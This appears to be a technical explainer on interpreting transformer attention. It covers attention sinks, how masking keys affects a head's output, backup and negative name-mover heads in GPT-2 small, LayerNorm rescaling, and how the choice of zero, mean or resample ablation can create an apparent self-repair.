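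Credit also isn't conserved, since 0.047 arrives and −0.13 leaves in the first case. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, use a similar approximation and accept this in exchange for stability. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) had already found that multiplying inputs by gradients fails to conserve credit in transformers, and proposed special rules for attention heads. Its method, CP-LRP, sends no credit through the attention weights, so it can show how much a token's value contributed at its current weight, but not why that weight was small.

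### Comparing scores before and after softmax

In *RCSTAT*, Mahapatra, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should use the pre-softmax scores directly, because softmax exaggerates the dominant tokens and flattens the differences among the rest. In one head of a small Llama model, prompt tokens relevant to the generated text had visibly higher scores, but their weights were hard to tell apart.

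For a single query, softmax discards only the offset common to all the scores, apart from rounding. Taking logarithms of the weights recovers the gaps between the scores. In the running example, the logarithms are −0.05, −3.05 and −6.05, which are spaced 3 apart, as the scores are.

Mahapatra and colleagues don't treat zero as the reference. They compare $X$, the scores that generated tokens give to the prompt, with $Y$, the scores that generated tokens give to one another. Their measure, *relative contextualization*, is

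$$Z = \max(X - Y, 0).$$

If a prompt token has a score of 3 and a generated token has a score of 1, $Z$ is 2. An upper bound on the average of $Z$, computed from how much the two distributions overlap, avoids the need to compare every pair of scores.

This reference would cancel the offset if both scores came from the same query, but the method pools scores from many queries, each of which can have its own offset. Mahapatra and colleagues also tried comparing scores only within each query, but didn't adopt this approach because it did poorly at choosing which keys and values to delete from the model's memory. The pooled offsets may carry useful information in practice, but softmax doesn't guarantee that they do.

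They report that their measure made attributions 2–3% more accurate on several tasks while using only 2% of the heads. This suggests the measure is useful, but part of the gain may come from choosing good heads. The tests also don't check whether individual tokens with low weights had been suppressed.

### Small weights and small contributions

The head's output depends on the values as well as the weights. In the running example, if key 1's value has length 0.1 and key 2's has length 20, key 1 contributes a vector of length 0.095. Key 2 contributes one of length 0.95, ten times as long, even though it has only 5% of the weight.

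A sink is the opposite case, with a large weight but a small contribution. Jantsch and colleagues describe earlier work that found raw attention weights to be an unreliable measure of importance and improved the measure by including the length of each value vector. Adding length isn't enough either, because a long value vector may not affect the prediction of interest, or another vector may cancel it out.

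They also calculate how sensitive a prediction is to a key's score:

$$\delta_j = a_j\, (v_j - o) \cdot \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the direction in which the head's output would raise the target word's score. Increasing a key's weight has to reduce the others, so the effect depends on how its value differs from the head's current output. If they are the same, changing the score has no effect at any weight. For a losing key, $\delta_j$ is close to zero because $a_j$ is, so it doesn't show what the key would contribute if it won.

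We can estimate the token's potential contribution by computing $v_j \cdot \lambda$ without the attention weight. A large result means the token would affect the prediction if the head attended to it, but doesn't show that the query matched its key. If the value is useful but the score is low, this suggests a poor match between the query and the key. A low weight despite a good score suggests that other tokens scored higher.

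### What masking does to the rest of the model

If we mask key $m$, the head's output becomes

$$o' = \frac{o - a_m v_m}{1 - a_m}.$$

Masking a key removes its contribution and increases the contributions of the other keys. If the masked key is a sink with a weight of 0.95 and a value of zero, the output becomes about 20 times larger. A head that was off now outputs a strong mixture of tokens that didn't match its query. The keys that gain weight were not suppressed in any useful sense, because the sink's role was to keep the head off when they didn't match.

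*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) separates the two effects of a sink in image generators. To test whether the model needs the sink to take up weight, one intervention adds $\log \eta$ to the sink's score, which multiplies its weight by $\eta$ and then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. In the running example, $\eta = 0.05$ changes the weights to about 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. To test whether the model needs the information in the sink's value, the other intervention replaces that value with zeros or with the average value and leaves the weights unchanged.

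Large weights don't settle this question. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) compresses a text into a single embedding at the first position, which then attracts 20–60% of the attention in some middle layers of the model. The paper treats this as only a correlation and tests for a causal effect by masking that position in one layer at a time, then in growing groups of layers from either end of the network. It measures how well the model reconstructs the text and answers unrelated questions, since a layer might matter for one but not the other.

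Masking a key also doesn't remove every trace of its token, because other tokens may have copied its information in earlier layers. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) removes the scores and values of one reasoning step from all the heads in a block and recomputes their outputs. The paper calls this an approximation, because removing the step would also have changed the keys and values of the steps after it. A small effect from masking may therefore mean only that the information is still available elsewhere.

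Masking a sink throughout a model can do far more damage than masking an ordinary token. Ran-Milo cites earlier work in which deleting sink tokens from a model's memory during long texts caused a catastrophic loss of performance. He also warns that training a model not to use its sink may produce another in a different position, head or layer.

To test a single key with near-zero weight, it is safer to mask the winning key for only one query in one head and leave the sink in place. If the tested key gains most of the freed weight, it scored well above the sink and the other remaining keys. If the sink gains most of it, the tested key had little support even without the winner. Masking can still alter the queries and keys in later layers, so we should run the model once with the later attention weights fixed and once with them free to change, as Xu and colleagues did with later expert selections.

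## Attention heads that become active when others are removed

The winner-take-all knock-out and the masking of single keys both removed rivals inside one competition. Whole attention heads don't compete in this way, because each head adds its output to a shared list of activations, the *residual stream*, and no max, top-k or softmax limits how many heads can contribute. Removing some heads can still make others more active. Researchers call this *self-repair*, in which later components change in ways that partly make up for the loss of a removed component.

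The best-known case comes from GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave it sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. One sentence begins with Mary and John going to a store and ends with "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". The model gives every possible next word a logit, and they subtracted the repeated name's logit from the correct name's. This *logit difference* averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time.

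### Name movers and their backups

Three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head), directly raise the correct name's logit the most. At the end of the sentence, they put an average attention weight of 0.59 on that name and copy it to the output, so Wang and colleagues call them *name movers*. They call two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, *negative name movers* because these also attend to names but lower their logits.

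Knocking out a head here means replacing its output with its average over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names. This average preserves the grammar and the fact that the head is outputting a name, but not which name. Knocking out all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, to about 3.4, so the knock-out alone makes the heads that do most of the copying look almost irrelevant.

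Some heads that had barely affected the logit difference were now its main contributors, and Wang and colleagues named eight of them *backup name movers*. The negative heads also reduced the logit difference less, and one of them, 10.7, even began to increase it.

Some of the backup heads were already active before the knock-out. Four of the eight behaved much like name movers, but more weakly. Two attended equally to both names and copied both. A head that adds 2 to the logit of "Mary" and 2 to the logit of "John" contributes nothing to the logit difference, so a head with a large output can have a contribution near zero.

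### Three explanations for the rise

A later component can contribute more after a knock-out for at least three reasons:

- It had evidence for the correct name, and the main heads were suppressing its response.
- It reads the main heads' output and works against it, so it has less to oppose once they are gone.
- The model rescales all the remaining contributions, and the component itself has not changed.

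Suppose the main heads contribute $M = 3$ to the logit difference, and 0 when removed. A suppressed component contributes $1 - 0.3M$, an opposing one contributes $-0.3M$, and a group of other components contributes a total of 9, which the model multiplies by 1.1 after the removal. Only the first of these three cases is suppression as defined here.

| Explanation | Intact | Main heads removed | Removed, scale frozen | Removed, but the component still receives their output |
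|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed response | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Opposition | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Rescaling | 9 | 9.9 | 9 | 9.9 |

The contribution rises by 0.9 in every row, so the size of the rise can't identify the cause. Freezing the scale distinguishes rescaling from the other two causes. Those two differ in what the component contributes once the main heads are removed. A component that was suppressed then supports the correct name, while an opposing component contributes nothing.

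The second explanation also has a stronger version, in which a component detects that the main heads have failed and switches on. Removing the main heads' output gradually would test this. The output of a switch should stay flat and then jump, whereas both formulas above give a linear change.

### How much comes from rescaling

Before computing the logits, GPT-2 applies *LayerNorm*, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. A head that predicts the right word usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges whatever is left.

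Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, work this out for a head with no later heads or neurons to respond to it. A head's *direct effect* (DE) is what its own output adds to the correct word's logit. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the removal, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

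Suppose the correct word's logit is 10, the removal takes away a direct effect of 0.5, and the divisor shrinks so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The 2% change of scale makes up for 38% of the loss, although no other component has changed its output.

They measured self-repair as $\Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$, which is 0.19 in this example. They tested single heads in several families of models on ordinary text. On the 2% of tokens where a head had its largest direct effect, rescaling made up for about 30% of that effect, averaged across many layers. Elsewhere they give 30% as a share of the *self-repair*, which is a different quantity. If later components restore 60% of a head's effect, then 30% of the effect is half of the repair. They limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 and treat the figure as a rough indication,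 but it is good evidence that rescaling matters.

Rescaling can't fully explain what happens in the name task, because dividing by a different positive number would not turn head 10.7's negative contribution into a positive one.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) found a much smaller share, attributing at most 4.5% of the responses checked in four larger models to rescaling. The two results need not conflict, because Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu replaced a neuron's signal with the opposite signal, which doesn't have to shorten the stream, whereas Rushing and Nanda removed whole heads.

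### Heads and neurons that stop opposing

The negative heads fit the second explanation well. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied what head 10.7 does on ordinary text. When earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", it lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. They call this *copy suppression*. When they removed everything else the head does, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

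In the name task, the name movers predict "Mary" and head 10.7 lowers "Mary". Without the name movers, head 10.7 has much less to lower. McDougall and colleagues added up the changes in the later heads' contributions and found that 39% of this repair came from the two negative heads, which were already active before the removal, lowering "Mary".

Larger models also have components that lower the answer's logit. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed whole attention layers from Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind, on 1,209 prompts that asked for facts. When they removed a middle layer, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this recovery came from another attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top-ranked word but lowered it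 less after the removal.

After removals in early layers, changes in attention contributed more to the response than the feed-forward layers did, but by layer 23 of 32 the feed-forward layers produced almost all of it. A figure such as 70% therefore doesn't show how much new support appeared and how much opposition stopped.

Wang and colleagues suggested that models learn to repair themselves because of *dropout*, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. But Chinchilla 7B repairs itself and was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary. Training does still affect the amount of repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that repair of head 9.9 grew as the model trained further on the name task.

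Rushing and Nanda traced part of the opposition to single neurons. They removed a head just before the last feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, and looked for the neuron that made up for most of the loss on each token. This neuron had usually been lowering the correct word's logit, and it lowered it less after the head was removed. Different neurons did this on different prompts. Across the tokens where repair was strongest, no neuron ranked among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of them.

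### Varying the strength of the removal

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general is opposition that already existed before the removal. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal for the answer. Each statement had a partner with the opposite answer, and the researchers moved these neurons step by step from their values on the statement to their values on its partner.

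They describe each step by a *dose*, $\lambda$. It is 1 in the intact model, 0 halfway between the two values, where the neurons favour neither answer, and −1 when the signal has fully reversed. The contribution of a later component $r$ to the correct answer was close to a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Straight lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at doses in between with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Slightly curved lines predicted them better, but the change was still gradual, which is good evidence against a switch.

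The intercept, $\text{own}_r$, distinguishes a suppressed response from opposition. It is what the component contributes when the main neurons favour neither answer. The slope alone is not enough, because a suppressed response of $1 - 0.3M$ and opposition of $-0.3M$ have the same slope.

The intercepts are negative for all four neurons that Ahmad and colleagues feature, one from each model. The neuron in Gemma-2-9B has a slope of −0.73 and intercepts of −0.33 on true statements and −0.10 on false ones. By the fitted line, it contributes −1.06 on true statements and −0.83 on false ones in the intact model. When the main signal is neutral, it still opposes the correct answer slightly. It supports the correct answer only once the main signal has partly reversed, and then it is opposing a wrong signal. For these neurons, the removal weakened opposition rather than uncovering suppressed support.

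The four are among the best-fitting examples, and all 81 components came from a search for ones that promote or suppress words related to truth. They are good evidence that opposition can look like backup, but they only weakly suggest that every backup works this way.

### What the backup heads had before

The backup heads in GPT-2 small are better candidates for suppression, because they already attend to the correct name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes one that puts an attention weight of 0.29 on that name in the intact model but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. Its contribution rises to 0.21 after the name movers are removed.

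Attention alone may be enough to find such heads. In the same paper, attention to the correct name in the intact model distinguished the known backup heads from other heads with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the evidence was present before any knock-out, although it did not show in a head's contribution to the answer.

The logit difference is also a useful control. Because the names are random, a head that outputs the same thing on every sentence or copies all names equally can't favour the correct name on average. A rise from 0.07 to 0.21 therefore means that the head distinguishes the two names, which a general increase in activity wouldn't show.

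In a more direct test, Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the activations that the name movers normally read, and the backup heads then copied names too. This suggests that both groups respond to the same evidence, and that something between them normally keeps the backup heads inactive. The test bypasses every component in between, so it doesn't identify which one is responsible. Backup heads also sometimes copy names in ordinary text when nothing has been removed, so "backup" describes their role in this task better than it describes what they do in general.

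The suppression probably changes where the heads attend. McDougall and colleagues found from the model's weights that backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers copy it, while negative heads attend to it more. Ahmad and colleagues found a similar pattern among ten later heads in GPT-2 small. The heads whose query weights best matched the name movers' output responded most to the name movers, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The key and value weights showed no such relation. If the suppression does act through the query, it lowers the attention score before the softmax.

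It is less clear what the backup heads read. McDougall and colleagues passed the effect of the removal into later heads' queries, with the LayerNorm scale frozen, and then deleted the part that represents the prediction of the correct name. Most backup heads responded about as before, so they must depend on some other information. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports experiments on heads that retrieve information from earlier in a text. Removing these heads completely made the backup heads contribute more. Removing their output only from what the backup heads read directly had almost no effect, or a slightly negative one, so the signal apparently reached the backup heads through other components. Copy-suppression heads did respond to the direct removal.

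Some of the eight backups may be opposing heads. Ahmad and colleagues exchanged the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 between sentences with the names swapped, and measured the slopes of the ten later heads.

| Head | Role according to Wang and colleagues | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | Backup that favoured the repeated name | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | Backup that copied both names | −0.084 |
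| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 |
| 10.10 | Backup similar to a name mover | −0.018 |
| 10.6 | Backup similar to a name mover | −0.012 (not reliably different from 0) |
| 10.1 | Backup similar to a name mover | −0.004 (not reliably different from 0) |

The backup heads most similar to name movers responded least. Among the backups, 11.2 responded most, but it had favoured the wrong name, so its rise may mostly reflect favouring that name less. Even 10.0, one of the three main heads, has a negative slope, which suggests that the two name movers in layer 9 partly suppress it. These results come from only one model and one task. The exchange also left 10.0 in place, so the slopes need not match the effects of removing all three main heads.

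One head's response can also hide another's. Head 11.10, the other negative head, at first gave a curved response with no reliable slope. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled head 10.7 together with the name movers, the response became a straight line and its slope nearly quadrupled. Head 10.7 had been absorbing most of the change before it reached 11.10. As in a winner-take-all block, removing only some of the suppressing components may not be enough to reveal a hidden response.

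These results are averages over many sentences, and self-repair varies greatly between prompts. Rushing and Nanda found tokens where later components restored almost nothing and others where they restored more than the head had contributed, so the prediction improved without it. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the effect hardly predicted how far the logit would fall when the head was removed. To learn why a backup head was quiet on a particular sentence, a researcher has to run the test on that sentence.

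### What replaces the removed output

A knock-out must replace the output it removes, and three replacements are common. *Zero ablation* uses zeros, *mean ablation* uses the average output over a reference set, and *resample ablation* uses the output from a different input.

Zero is rarely a neutral value inside a transformer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be a component's resting state. Later components may rely on the average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation partly because zeros gave them noisy results. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that more components had to be kept under zero ablation for the model to keep performing well. We would expect this if zeroing even an irrelevant component disturbs the relevant ones.

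The dose formula shows how a poor choice can create a backup. If a main neuron's value is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, replacing it with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{a + a' - 2v}{a' - a}.$$

Suppose the main neuron's value is 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner, and a later component contributes $-0.5\lambda$. This component adds no evidence of its own and only opposes the main neuron. The table shows the results for the true statement.

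| Replacement | Value | Dose | Later component's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Resample from a true statement | 6 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Mean | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Resample from a false statement | 4 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Zero | 0 | −5 | 2.5 |

Zero ablation gives the component a signal that the statement is extremely false, and the component's output opposes that signal. As a result, it looks as if the component has become active and strongly supports the correct answer. In real models the response levels off at such extreme inputs, so 2.5 is an exaggeration, but the sign would mislead in the same way.

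Something similar may explain why head 10.7 went from opposing the correct name to favouring it. A purely opposing head's effect should be zero when the main signal is gone, but it would change sign if the replacement pushed the signal past neutral on some sentences.

Replacing a head's output with zeros also distorts the LayerNorm scale. Rushing and Nanda removed a head from Pythia-160M on the tokens where it helped most, and counted how often LayerNorm then enlarged the rest of the residual stream. This happened on 90.7% of tokens when they replaced the head's output with a resampled one, 98.8% with the mean and 100% with zeros. In another test, they removed a head from the last layer, where only the scale could change as a result. Replacing its output with zeros sometimes raised the correct word's logit, even though the head had been supporting that word.

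The mean is safer, but it can also be unnatural, because the average of a head's outputs for a hundred different names may be a pattern that no single name produces. The mean is also neutral only on average. When Ahmad and colleagues replaced the two layer-9 name movers with their means, the typical dose was close to zero for both, but it fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 8% of sentence pairs for head 9.9 and on 40% for head 9.6.

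Resampling uses values that the model produces on other inputs, though they may not fit the rest of the current input. The result depends on which input supplies the value, so a stable answer takes many draws. McGrath and colleagues used 15 for each prompt and still found large differences between draws. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) tests a fourth choice, a constant chosen to minimize the model's loss. This limits the damage from the replacement, but a value chosen for good predictions may still favor one name over the other.

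The best test for a silent head is to gradually move the main heads' outputs between values they take on real inputs, with the LayerNorm scale frozen. If the silent head already supports the correct name when the main signal is neutral, the main heads were suppressing evidence it had. If its support appears only after the signal has reversed, the knock-out probably created that support.
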